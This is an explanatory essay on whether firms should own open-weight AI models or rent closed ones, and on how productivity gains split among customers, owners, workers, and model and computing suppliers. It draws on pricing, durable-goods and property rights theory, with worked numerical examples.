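# Owning versus renting AI capability, and who captures the productivity gains

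## What it means to own or rent an AI model

Large language models are the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A firm or worker can rent one by paying a company that runs it on its own machines. Some developers also publish models that anyone can download and run, which advocates call owning. The choice between renting and owning may affect who gets the extra money or time when AI makes work faster or better. It also matters for safety, because a developer that publishes a model gives up control over what others do with it.

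### Weights, tokens, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program for using them. Developers set the weights by training, which means running huge amounts of text through the program and adjusting the numbers until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Models range from under one billion weights to nearly three trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). At two bytes per weight, a common format, one billion weights take up two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Three trillion take up six terabytes and need several specialised servers.

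Running a finished model is called inference. Suppose a small law office wants the payment dates from a contract. Its software sends the contract to the model with an instruction. The program running the model cuts the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, passes them through the weights and produces a reply one token at a time. A contract of 3,000 words comes to about 4,000 tokens. Suppliers count the tokens going in and coming out, and quote a price per million of each. The office's software reaches the supplier through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

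The office could also fine-tune the model by collecting a few hundred contracts with the correct answers and training it a little further on them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a new version of the model. The party that holds the weights also holds this new version.

### From renting to owning

The supplier of a closed model keeps the weights, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, based on what the developer releases. Five arrangements matter to a user, and they differ in who holds each of four powers.

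| Arrangement | Who can see the data | Who can change the model | Who can raise the price | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Supplier, and the employer on a company account | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| API rental of a closed model | Supplier, or a cloud company that runs the model for it | Supplier; the user only through a fine-tuning service | Supplier | Supplier |
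| Hosted open-weight access | Host | Host; the user if the host accepts tuned copies | Host, but the user can move | Host, but the user can move |
| Self-hosting on rented processors | User, on machines the cloud company controls | User | Cloud company, for the machines | Cloud company, for the machines |
| Local deployment | User | User | Nobody, for the model itself | Nobody |

Subscribers have the least control. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT accounts, allow the company to train models on a user's conversations unless the user opts out. The company must give 30 days' notice of a price rise, which takes effect at the next renewal. It may discontinue the service if it gives notice and refunds unused prepayments. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have similar rules on training and price rises, but allow the company to change, suspend or end the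 service without notice.

An employer, as well as the provider, can have control over an employee's account. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that an employer's administrators may be able to read, share and remove what staff write on ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organisations. An individual account can also become part of the employer's workspace if the worker opened it with a work email address.

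API rental comes with better terms on data, though not on price. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, Anthropic may not train on a customer's content. New rates apply 30 days after Anthropic posts them. Anthropic may end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, and the customer may leave at any time. Anthropic may also suspend access on several grounds, including a material increase in its cost of providing the service, and it accepts no liability for losses a suspension causes the customer. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, which a newer version replaced in January 2026, gave 14 days' notice of price changes. If an update made the service materially worse, the customer's remedy was to terminate.

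Some suppliers let API customers fine-tune a closed model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat fine-tuning as a service, and customers lose access to Anthropic's services when their contract ends. They keep their training examples but can no longer use the tuned model. Anthropic may also designate "Covered Models", for which it can retain and review a customer's requests even where it had promised to retain nothing. Customers can also use Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but they pay Anthropic's current rates there unless they have negotiated otherwise.

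A hosted open-weight model can have many sellers, because any company with suitable machines may offer it if the licence permits. Gillin describes one example, OpenRouter, which connects users to hundreds of models from dozens of providers through one interface. The host still sees the requests and sets its own price. But a user who dislikes the price can send the same requests to another host and get much the same model, though hosts differ in speed and in how far they compress the weights. Prices can still rise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that the Chinese developer DeepSeek multiplied its charge for output by between 2.3 and 4.6 in August 2026. The weights DeepSeek had already published remained available to its competitors.

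A user who self-hosts on rented processors copies the model's weights onto a cloud company's machines and runs the model there. The user decides which version runs and for how long. The cloud company can raise the rent or close the account, and the user then has to spend time setting up the model elsewhere but doesn't lose it. Privacy depends on the cloud contract, since the data sit on the cloud company's hardware.

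With local deployment, the user no longer rents the hardware either. The data can stay on site, and the model can work without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. The owner still has to pay for electricity and repairs and do the work of running the model. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers about open models, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the complexity of deployment.

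### What the holder of a copy owns

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan compares using closed models to renting and using open models to owning. He works for the AI company Reflection and so has an interest in the matter. The comparison is a good one when it comes to whether users can keep a model. Websites can take down a model file, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall the copies that people have already made. This protects a small firm from losing a tool it depends on, but it is a serious problem for a developer that later discovers its model is dangerous.

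In other respects, owning a model is more like owning a book, where the reader owns the copy but not the copyright. A firm that downloads a model gets a licence to use it. Some licences restrict commercial use, and Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models, so a firm has to read the licence before it builds a business on the model. It is not certain that weights need a licence at all. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, leaves open whether weights are free "by their nature" or require a legal instrument to make them so.

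Owning an AI model, in the sense that matters here, requires both a usable copy and the right to keep using it. Software installed on a customer's own machine may not come with that right. OpenAI, for example, supplies some customers with programs to install on their own systems and use with its services, but its terms require them to delete every copy when the contract ends.

Owning a downloaded copy of a model does not entitle its holder to the next version. OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and did not do so for another language model until August 2025. Anyone who had built on GPT-2 hoping for a successor they could also download would have had to wait six years or go elsewhere. The holder of a downloaded copy also has to find and install corrections, whereas the supplier of a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once.

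Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the required information about training data, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can open or restrict each component separately. Another OECD paper, *AI openness*, explains why "open source",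 a term from software, fits AI poorly.

A small firm can run and fine-tune the model without the missing training data, and it could not afford to repeat the training anyway. The missing data matter more if the developer stops publishing weights. Others can then adapt the last release but cannot readily reproduce it, whereas programmers can continue developing an abandoned open-source program from its source code. Owners of copies therefore still depend on someone with a great deal of money choosing to publish the next model. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months.

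### The gain and its five recipients

A firm has a productivity gain when it produces more, or better, from the same inputs, or the same from fewer. Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms*, worked out a way to trace where such a gain goes. They start from the fact that a firm's revenue equals what it pays out, counting profit as a payment to the owners of its capital:

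pY = wL + rK + mM

Here Y is output and p its price, L is labour and w the wage, K is capital and r its return, M is purchased materials and m their price. Comparing two periods gives a second equation, in which Δ means "change in" and each s is that input's share of revenue:

ΔY/Y − s_L(ΔL/L) − s_K(ΔK/K) − s_M(ΔM/M) = s_L(Δw/w) + s_K(Δr/r) + s_M(Δm/m) − Δp/p

The left side is the growth in output that extra inputs do not account for. The right side is how that growth is distributed through higher wages, higher returns to capital, higher prices for suppliers and lower prices for customers. If output rises 5% with the same inputs, and wages and all prices don't change, the owners of capital get the whole 5%.

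For their study of airlines, Lieberman and colleagues split fuel from other purchases. Splitting AI purchases into models and computing in the same spirit gives a simpler sum for the present question:

**G = C + P + W + F + H**

- G is the value of the gain before the firm pays for AI, but after its other costs of using it, such as the hours staff spend checking output.
- C goes to customers as lower prices.
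- P goes to the firm's owners as profit.
- W goes to workers as pay or free time.
- F goes to the model supplier as fees.
- H goes to the computing supplier as hardware or hosting charges.

F and H are total payments, whereas the airline formula counts only changes in a supplier's price. F and H show where the money goes, but they overstate suppliers' profits because suppliers also have costs. An API customer usually has no separate H, because the model supplier pays for computing out of F.

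Suppose AI brings a bookkeeping practice a gain (G) of $5,000 a month. The practice pays a fee (F) of $600 to rent a closed model, cuts its clients' bills by $1,500 and raises pay by $400, which leaves the owners $2,500. If the supplier doubles its fee, the owners keep $1,900, although G stays the same. Now suppose the practice switches to an open-weight model that does the job equally well with no extra staff time, so F falls to zero. If rented processors cost $200 a month, the owners keep $2,900. If they cost $900, the owners keep $2,200, less than under the original fee, because the computing supplier now takes more than the model supplier did.

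How much users keep also depends on whether they work for themselves. A self-employed translator is both owner and worker, and so keeps P + W. An employee keeps only W, and the employer's choice between renting and owning quite possibly has no effect on W.

The airline figures show that gains can be split in unexpected ways. Between 1980 and 1990, the average gain at seven large US carriers was 8.0% of revenue, yet customers gained 18.0%, while employees lost 4.8% and fuel suppliers lost 10.3%. Most of the airlines made their largest gains in the decade after 2000, but about half of those gains went to the fuel supply chain, and shareholders and employees got little or nothing. AI suppliers could also capture a large share of the gains, although their customers, unlike the airlines, may be able to download a model and run it themselves.

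*The Value-Sharing Diamond* (Balasubramanian, Lieberman and Testoni, 2025) studied 16 US airlines from 1980 to 2019 and found that several parties shared the gains while capital bore most of the losses. Large airlines differ greatly from small firms using AI, but the finding suggests a cost of owning that the monthly sum leaves out. A firm that buys a server and then has little use for it bears the loss, whereas a renter can cancel.

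In the theoretical model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), falling computing costs always benefit the AI model's supplier and consumers, but they can reduce the profits of the firms in between.

### What would answer the question

The best evidence would come from randomly assigning similar small firms to rent a closed model or run an open-weight one, then following them for several years. Researchers would need each firm's output, prices, hours, pay, profit, AI fees and computing charges. Airlines are easier to study because they report passenger miles, fuel use and much else, while small private firms rarely publish comparable data. AI also changes the quality of work, which complicates the measurement even with complete accounts. In the airline calculation, for example, a higher price for a better service appears as a loss to customers.

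Balasubramanian and colleagues describe research that measures several recipients at once as sparse, and the evidence on AI is similarly fragmented. Experiments in firms can measure G, or the part of it that comes from particular tasks, but not who receives it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a gain on a task is no evidence that the surplus reaches workers' pay. Price lists and market data provide evidence on F and H, and pay records on W. Contracts establish what a supplier may do, but finding out what suppliers have done requires case reports. Combining all this evidence in one sum means assuming that the firms behind each number are similar, when they often differ in size, country and the year they were studied.

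## Pricing theory: how much of the gain a supplier can charge for

The most a supplier can charge depends on the customer's outside option, which is the best alternative to buying from that supplier. A customer with a good alternative will refuse a high price that a customer without one would pay.

### The price ceiling

Suppose a closed model makes a task worth $100 to a small firm. An open-weight model does the job less well and makes it worth $80. Running the open-weight model would cost the firm $5, and switching to it would cost $10 in staff time and mistakes. Walking away from the closed model would therefore leave the firm with 80 − 5 − 10 = $65. The firm will rent at price p only if renting leaves it at least as well off:

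100 − p ≥ 65, so p ≤ $35

Now suppose that no open-weight model exists, and the firm's only alternative is to do the task by hand, which is worth $20 after costs. The supplier can then charge up to $80. The firm rents the closed model in both cases and may never try the open-weight one, but having that option guarantees it at least $65 of the $100 instead of $20.

In general, if V_c and V_o are what the closed and open-weight models make the task worth, r is the running cost, s the switching cost and V_h the net value of doing the task by hand, the ceiling is

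p_max = V_c − max(V_o − r − s, V_h)

As long as the open-weight model is the better fallback, this comes to (V_c − V_o) + r + s. Each extra dollar of switching cost raises the ceiling by a dollar, so if switching costs $25 instead of $10, the supplier can charge $50 for the same model. Above $55, the firm would rather do the task by hand than switch, and the open-weight model no longer limits the price.

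Progress in closed models doesn't raise the amount the firm is guaranteed. If the closed model improves until the task is worth $120, the ceiling rises to $55 and the firm is still guaranteed $65. If the open-weight model improves from $80 to $90 instead, the ceiling falls to $25 and the guaranteed amount rises to $75.

Switching is usually a one-time cost, so the cost per task depends on how much a firm uses AI. If switching costs $1,000, a firm with 100 tasks pays $10 per task, while one with 1,000 tasks pays $1. Other things equal, a supplier can therefore charge the lighter user more per task before switching becomes worthwhile.

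The price may be well below the ceiling, because closed models also compete with each other. If a second closed model makes the task worth $95, rents for $10 and costs the same $10 to switch to, the first supplier can charge no more than $25.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an effect of this kind in China, where DeepSeek's prices have anchored other suppliers' prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched. The evidence is an industry report, so it is suggestive at best. The same paper argues that suppliers can protect their margins through features around the model, such as stored memory and proprietary formats for connecting it to other software. These raise s, so a customer can become harder to move even while the price per token falls. A supplier may also demand better terms after a customer has built its work around the model, which is a problem of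 bargaining and ownership.

### Price menus, and who gains from a cheap rival

A supplier rarely knows the most any one customer would pay. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) models a single supplier that knows how values vary across users but not the value to each user. The supplier would offer a menu of plans and let users choose. Because a high-value user could pick a small, cheap plan meant for someone else, the supplier would make the small plans worse than they need to be, or not offer them.

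In one version of their model, a single number θ between 0 and 1 sums up how much a user gets out of AI. The supplier decides what to offer each user according to a "virtual value":

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users below θ, and f(θ) measures how many users are close to θ. The term after the minus sign reflects the revenue the supplier loses from higher-value users when it improves its offer to a user at θ. If φ(θ) is zero or negative, the supplier sells that user nothing.

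In the paper's numerical example, the supplier shuts out everyone with θ below 1/3, which is 56% of users. All of them would have gained more from some service than it cost to provide. The example's formulas give the following results for two of the remaining users, with units scaled to dollars.

| | Mid-range user (θ = 0.5) | Highest-value user (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the service | $25.00 | $800 |
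| Upfront fee | $8.30 | $71 |
| Payment for tokens | $12.50 | $588 |
| Price per token | Twice the supplier's cost | Equal to the supplier's cost |
| User keeps | $4.20 | $142 |
| Supplier's profit | $14.60 | $71 |

The mid-range user keeps 22% of the gain left after the supplier's costs, and the highest-value user keeps 67%. A small firm with modest needs does badly under this pricing because the supplier has to leave high-value users enough of the gain to stop them from choosing a smaller plan. The paper's abstract mentions higher markups for more intensive users, which fits the total profit on each user, but the markup per token falls as value rises.

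In slides on a later version, Bergemann and colleagues add a cheap open-weight rival that anyone can use at cost. Low-value users take the open-weight model. Mid-range users stay with the closed supplier, which sells them just enough tokens that they have no reason to top up with the rival's. High-value users buy the same quantity as they would from a monopolist. It seems to follow that they pay less too, since they could otherwise switch to the improved mid-range plan, but the saving is small relative to their bills.

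Users the supplier previously shut out therefore gain a service, and mid-range users get a better deal without leaving. In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin likewise advises a closed supplier facing such a rival to cut prices for mid-range users. But the result assumes that fine-tuning the open-weight model brings no benefit, which leaves out one of the main reasons for owning a model. It also leaves out switching costs, which would weaken the rival.

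Real API prices don't look much like the menu in the table. Suppliers generally charge developers a flat price per token, which Smolin takes as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, they may be able to charge more than they do today once growth is no longer the priority. The revised paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), finds that under the most profitable contract, buyers commit to a budget in advance and the supplier then prices tokens at cost.

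### When every firm rents from the same supplier

The price ceiling above is based on a fixed value of doing a task by hand, but that value can change when most firms adopt AI, because displaced workers compete for other jobs and their wages fall. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. In one sector, each firm sells its own variety of a product, and new firms enter until none makes a profit. Firms that adopt AI need no unskilled workers. The displaced workers all move to a second sector, which doesn't use AI, and push down unskilled wages there.

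The supplier can charge each firm an access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit the firm produces. Firms pass the usage fee on to customers by adding it to their costs and then applying their normal markup. With a markup of one third, a $3 rise in the usage fee raises the product's price by $4.

An access fee doesn't change the cost of making each additional unit, but it adds to a firm's fixed costs, so fewer firms survive. In the model, the number of firms is proportional to Y/(F + φ), where Y is national income, F is a firm's fixed cost at home and φ now stands for the access fee. A fee as large as F would halve the number of firms even if income stayed the same, leaving customers with fewer varieties to choose from. The surviving firms make no profit with or without the fee, so their owners don't bear it in the long run. All firms in the model are the same size, but in practice a fixed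 fee would burden small firms most.

The supplier can raise its fees only until a firm would do better going back to the old method while its rivals keep using AI. This limits the usage fee to

p_X ≤ m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ−1)) − L

where m is the cost of making one unit the old way, L is the cost of the skilled labour that an adopting firm still needs, and σ measures how readily customers switch between varieties. Suppose m is $10, L is $2 and σ is 4, and ignore any further change in wages. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $8 per unit. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $5, the supplier can add an access fee of about 1.9 times F before any firm gives up AI. A cap on one fee therefore shifts the charge to the other, and Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator would have to restrain both.

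The unskilled wage is part of m, so as displaced workers become cheaper to hire, the old method becomes a better alternative to AI and the supplier has to charge less. Lower wages therefore give firms that rent AI more bargaining power, even though the workers lose.

Displaced workers may lose again if the supplier later raises its price, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". The increase makes the adopting sector's products more expensive, and displaced workers buy those products too. A small increase also brings back no jobs, because firms in this model adopt AI either completely or not at all. Economists would normally expect a higher price for a labour-saving machine to help the workers it replaces, because firms would use fewer machines and rehire some of them.

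Double harm is most likely when people spend a substantial share of their income on the adopting sector's products and when skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the other sector. If the other sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in fixed proportions, a price rise can help unskilled workers, because it sends skilled workers back to that sector to work alongside them.

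The model's most important assumption is that the supplier's profits leave the economy, so every dollar of either fee reduces national income. If the supplier's owners lived in the country and spent their profits there, much of that loss would disappear, although higher product prices and fewer firms would still do harm. The assumption suits a country that imports its AI, and Athey and Scott Morton suggest that it also approximates one where few people share in the profits. It fits the United States less well, because several of the largest suppliers are based there, though American workers who own no shares in them may also receive little of the profit.

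By contrast, the pricing formulas in Lehr and Restrepo (2025) imply that an AI company concerned mainly with labour-market stability should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.) The disagreement appears to depend on whether a higher price slows displacement. A higher price could slow it while firms are still deciding whether to adopt AI, but in Athey and Scott Morton's model they have already adopted it.

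Athey and Scott Morton mention open models as a possible restraint on prices but leave them out of the equations. Adding one would give firms a fallback besides the old method. The cheaper fallback would then limit what the supplier could charge, as in the price ceiling above.

### Why a supplier might prefer renting to selling

A supplier with pricing power could sell copies of its model instead of renting access, but an old argument about durable goods suggests that it would earn less. Suppose 100 firms value a year's use of a machine at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each machine lasts two years and costs nothing to make. A monopolist that rents out the machines earns the most by charging $50 a year. Fifty firms rent each year, and the monopolist earns $5,000 over the two years.

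If the monopolist sells the machine instead, it will want to cut the price in the second year to attract the firms that haven't bought. Buyers can anticipate this, and some will wait. The best it can do is sell to 40 firms at $90 and then to another 30 at $30, which brings in $4,500. Buyers as a group end up $750 better off than under renting. For this reason, Bulow (1982) argued in *Durable-Goods Monopolists* that renting is more profitable. A monopolist that rents still owns all the machines, so a later price cut would reduce its income from every one of them.

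The argument is weaker for a product that soon loses its value. If the machine is only a fifth as useful in the second year, renting brings in $3,000 and selling about $2,880, so the advantage of renting shrinks from 10% of revenue to 4%. AI models seem closer to this case. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reports frequent turnover among the leading models, based on data from two services that sell access to models. A buyer who wants the best model would soon have to buy again.

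But weights don't wear out. A model that can find the payment dates in a contract today will still be able to in five years, and a law office may need nothing better. For a stable task like this, a model is durable, and Bulow's argument applies more strongly. A firm that owned such a copy would also have a lasting outside option when the supplier of a newer model set its price.

Economists have found other cases where the argument fails. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, found that renting is not always more profitable when the number of buyers is finite. McAfee and Wiseman, in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, found that when a seller must pay for production capacity, even a tiny capacity cost can prevent the fall in price to production cost that the economist Ronald Coase predicted. This second objection may matter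 less for weights, since a developer needs almost no capacity to distribute more copies of a file.

Suppliers may have reasons other than Bulow's for renting their models. United Shoe Machinery, an American manufacturer, leased its machines and refused to sell them, and a court treated the policy as an abuse of monopoly. Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990) re-examined the case and concluded that monopoly pricing explained only a few details of the leases, most of which looked efficient. AI suppliers also have practical reasons to rent. Many customers lack the hardware to run a large model, and a supplier that keeps the weights can correct faults and watch for misuse. Most importantly, a buyer could copy the weights and compete with the developer more easily than a buyer of a shoe machine could compete with its manufacturer. This is probably a better explanation than Bulow's for why suppliers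 don't sell their best models.

### The openness trap

A government could require suppliers to open their models if they won't do so voluntarily. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show how such a rule could raise prices at first. In the November 2026 version of their model, an established developer supplies a firm that builds an application, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. The established developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. "Openness" here includes weights, documentation, tools and rights to adapt the AI model.

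Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the firm uses it more. But some of what the developer publishes also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. Working in the other direction, the firm gains experience with the first model that doesn't carry over to the rival's. If the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the firm stays when

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is the work the firm put into adapting the model in the first period, k is how much that experience helps later, and η₁ is the openness of the first model.

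When k is small, the developer charges the high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that the firm will leave ("Harvest"). When k is intermediate, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the firm stays ("Defend"). When k is large, it charges the low fee so that the firm uses the model heavily and gains experience that will keep it from leaving later ("Dominate").

A rule requiring full openness removes the reason for the low fee. The rival's model becomes so easy to adopt that the developer can't keep the firm even with a low fee, so it charges the high fee while it can. At the values Xu and colleagues use in several of their illustrations, with k at 0.26, the developer charges 0.5 without the rule and sets openness at 1.41 out of a maximum of 1.5. With the rule, openness rises to 1.5 and the fee rises to 2.5. The firm's work on adapting the model falls by 42% in the first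 period and rises by 4% in the second, when it can use the rival's model. Total welfare, which counts the profits of all three companies and the benefit to users, falls by about 3%.

But the loss is sensitive to k. If k is 0.25 instead of 0.26, the fee still jumps, but the same rule raises welfare by about 6% because the later benefit outweighs the early harm. With these values, the early price rises whenever k is between about 0.237 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range Xu and colleagues study, but welfare falls only above 0.257. They also find that the trap can disappear when the firm's experience carries over to other models. So the paper gives a reason to check how suppliers would respond to an openness rule, but it is a weak argument against openness in general.

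A subsidy for using AI can misfire in a similar way. In another of their illustrations, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the government pays 0.5 per unit of use. For some values of k, the subsidy leads the developer to switch from the low fee to the high one. The firm then pays 2.0 net of the subsidy, up from 0.8 before it was introduced.

Both results depend on the established developer being the only seller in the first period, even when its model is fully open. That could be true if its licence stopped other companies from hosting the model, or if the rule covered documentation and tools but not weights. But if the rule required the developer to publish its weights under a licence that let anyone host them, other companies could offer the same model straight away, and the developer would struggle to charge five times the original fee.

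## Ownership theory: how control changes bargaining and investment

When a firm adapts its work to one supplier's model, switching suppliers becomes more expensive, so the supplier can demand better terms. A firm that expects this may decide not to adapt its work. Economists call this problem hold-up. The property rights theory of the firm explains how ownership can prevent it and what drawbacks that protection has.

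### Gaps in the contract

The theory begins with *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986). Because no contract can cover everything, the paper defines ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells well, and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the press decides whether to print it, and can hold out for a larger share of the extra profit.

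A contract for an AI model has many such gaps. It might fix the price per token for a year without settling how long a particular version will stay available, how fast it will run at busy times or which requests it will start to refuse. The supplier decides these things because it holds the weights, unless the firm has its own copy.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as the right to exclude others from using it. The supplier of a closed model has this right. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has only part of it, in a sense, because the developer can't take the copy away but the holder can't stop anyone else from getting one. The copy protects its holder from hold-up but gives them nothing to charge others for.

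### A $30 investment

Suppose a firm can spend $30 adapting its work to a particular model by writing instructions, checking test answers and retraining staff. The adaptation is worth $50 with that model and nothing with any other.

If the firm rents, the supplier can renegotiate after the firm has spent the $30. The firm can't recover that money, so it will accept any deal that leaves it part of the $50. If the two sides split the $50 equally, the firm gets $25, which is $5 less than it spent. A firm that expects this doesn't invest, and the supplier gets nothing either. If the firm holds the model, it keeps the whole $50, so it invests.

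The supplier would do better to promise in advance to take less than $20. But the firm has to believe the promise, and the supplier could break it in ways the contract doesn't cover.

Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, gives a general version in which each side receives what it could earn without the other, plus half of whatever they gain by dealing. If an adaptation costs x and is worth u with the current model and v with another, the firm's return is

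v + ½(u − v) − x = ½u + ½v − x

In the example, u is $50, v is zero and x is $30, so the return is −$5. If $20 of the gain would survive a move to another model, v is $20, the return rises to +$5 and the firm invests. The firm would invest at any v above $10.

Most firms can also choose how much to invest. Suppose spending x dollars on adaptation brings a gain of 20√x dollars. A firm that keeps the whole gain will spend $100 and gain $200. A firm that expects to keep half will spend only $25, and the total gain falls to $100 before the supplier takes its share.

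A third party can make hold-up worse. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs an agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef expects half, or 120, and learns it.

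A company that hosts an open-weight model is like a skipper who doesn't own the yacht. A firm using the model can hire another host, so the host can't demand a share of the firm's $50. If the firm instead uses an application built on somebody else's closed model, and can replace neither the application nor the model, it may have to split the $50 with the application's developer and the model's owner and keep about $17.

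### The developer's reason to invest

When one party gains control of an asset, another normally loses it. Grossman and Hart therefore conclude that control should go to the party whose investment matters more. They apply this to insurance agents and their lists of clients. If clients stay because an agent serves them well, the agent has a good case for owning the list. If the company owned it, the company could raise its prices and drive the clients away, and the agent would lose the renewal commissions. The case for agent ownership is weaker in life insurance, where customers seldom switch, whatever the agent does.

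The developer invests by improving the model. Suppose it can spend $20 per customer on an improvement worth $50 to the firm in the example. If the developer keeps the weights and takes half the gain, it gets $25, which covers the $20, so it makes the improvement. If it has to give every new version away, it gets nothing and has no financial reason to make the improvement.

| | Developer keeps the weights | Firm holds every version |
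|---|---|---|
| Firm spends $30 on adaptation | No | Yes |
| Developer spends $20 on improvement | Yes | No |
| Firm's return | $25 | $20 |
| Developer's return | $5 | $0 |

Renting is better for both sides here. But if the improvement cost $10 and was worth only $25, the firm would get $12.50 by renting and $20 by owning.

The trade-off is probably milder for AI models than for yachts or printing presses. As Moore says, two people can't both control the same physical asset, but they can hold copies of the same file. A developer can also publish one version and keep the next closed, so the firm can adapt the published version and keep the whole gain, while the developer can still charge for what the newer version adds. The developer's incentive to invest weakens most if it has to publish everything.

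### Competition, contracts, reputation and portability

The equal split assumes that the two parties bargain, but a small firm usually pays a posted price. A supplier can't easily charge one bookkeeping practice more just because the practice has come to depend on it. It has to raise the price for everyone, and it may then lose customers who are still free to choose. Customers therefore face the risk of hold-up together, and that risk is greatest when a supplier has many dependent customers and few new ones left to win.

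Competition between suppliers is strongest before the firm invests, which limits how much it helps. Suppliers that expect to take $25 later may offer discounts now to win the customer. A discount compensates the firm but doesn't give it a reason to adapt its work, because the firm keeps the discount either way and still saves $5 by not investing. Sharing the cost would work better, because if the supplier paid half the $30, the firm would spend $15 to get $25. Hart and Moore rule out such arrangements in their model, but a supplier could share a bill that both sides can check, such as a consultant's fee. The cost of the time staff spend learning would be harder to share.

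A long contract protects the firm from price rises, but it is less effective against changes that are hard to define, such as a decline in the quality of answers. A small firm on standard terms isn't protected even from price rises unless it can negotiate.

Reputation may fill some of the gaps in contracts, since a supplier that exploits its customers will deter others. Grossman and Hart accept that reputation can enforce unwritten promises, but they see no clear reason why it should favour one pattern of ownership over another. Reputation is likely to work better against a price rise, which everyone can see, than against a gradual loss of quality. It also works less well on a supplier that needs cash quickly.

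Portability seems to be the strongest reply. If the adaptation consists mainly of written instructions and the firm's own documents, much of it may work with another model after some testing. With $40 of the $50 portable, the firm would keep $45 even after the supplier renegotiated. But a firm that fine-tunes a model on a closed supplier's service can't take the tuned model to another supplier. The case for owning is fairly weak for a firm that only writes prompts, and much stronger for one that fine-tunes or builds its software around a supplier's special features.

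How much portability helps also depends on how the parties bargain. Moore credits de Meza and Lockwood (1998) with showing that a different bargaining rule can radically change the theory's predictions. If the firm's alternative affects the deal only when it is worth more than half the gain, a portable value of $20 makes no difference, and the firm still gets $25 and doesn't invest. The portable value would have to exceed $30 for the firm to invest, compared with $10 when the parties split the surplus equally.

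A renter might also spend money just to bargain better. If spending $8 to keep a second model ready raises v by $20, the equal split gives the firm another $10, so it gains $2 even though the spending produces nothing. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) point to extensions of the theory in which taking an asset away from someone improves their incentives, for example by discouraging this kind of spending to get a larger share. They also cite several empirical studies that support the property rights approach, though these long predate large language models.

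### Agreeing the split in advance

Hold-up would disappear if the parties could agree how to split the gain before they invested and then stick to it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this case. A "generalist" develops a model, and a "domain specialist", such as a company that makes software for law offices, adapts it and sells the result. They move in this order:

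1. They bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue.
2. The generalist brings the model to performance level α₀, at a cost of φ₀.
3. The specialist raises performance to α₁, at a cost of φ₁, or leaves it unchanged.

If r(α₁) is the revenue from the finished product, their profits are

U_G = δr(α₁) − φ₀ and U_D = (1 − δ)r(α₁) − φ₁

A larger share of revenue gives either side more reason to invest. In the paper's main example, revenue equals performance, and each side's cost is proportional to the square of the improvement it makes, with coefficient c₀ for the generalist and c₁ for the specialist. If the generalist's share is δ, the generalist contributes δ/(2c₀) to performance and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

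Laufer and colleagues compare several ways of choosing δ. If improvement costs the specialist twice as much as the generalist, their formulas give these results, scaled to dollars.

| How the parties choose the split | Generalist's share of revenue | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist dictates it | 33% | $100 | $200 |
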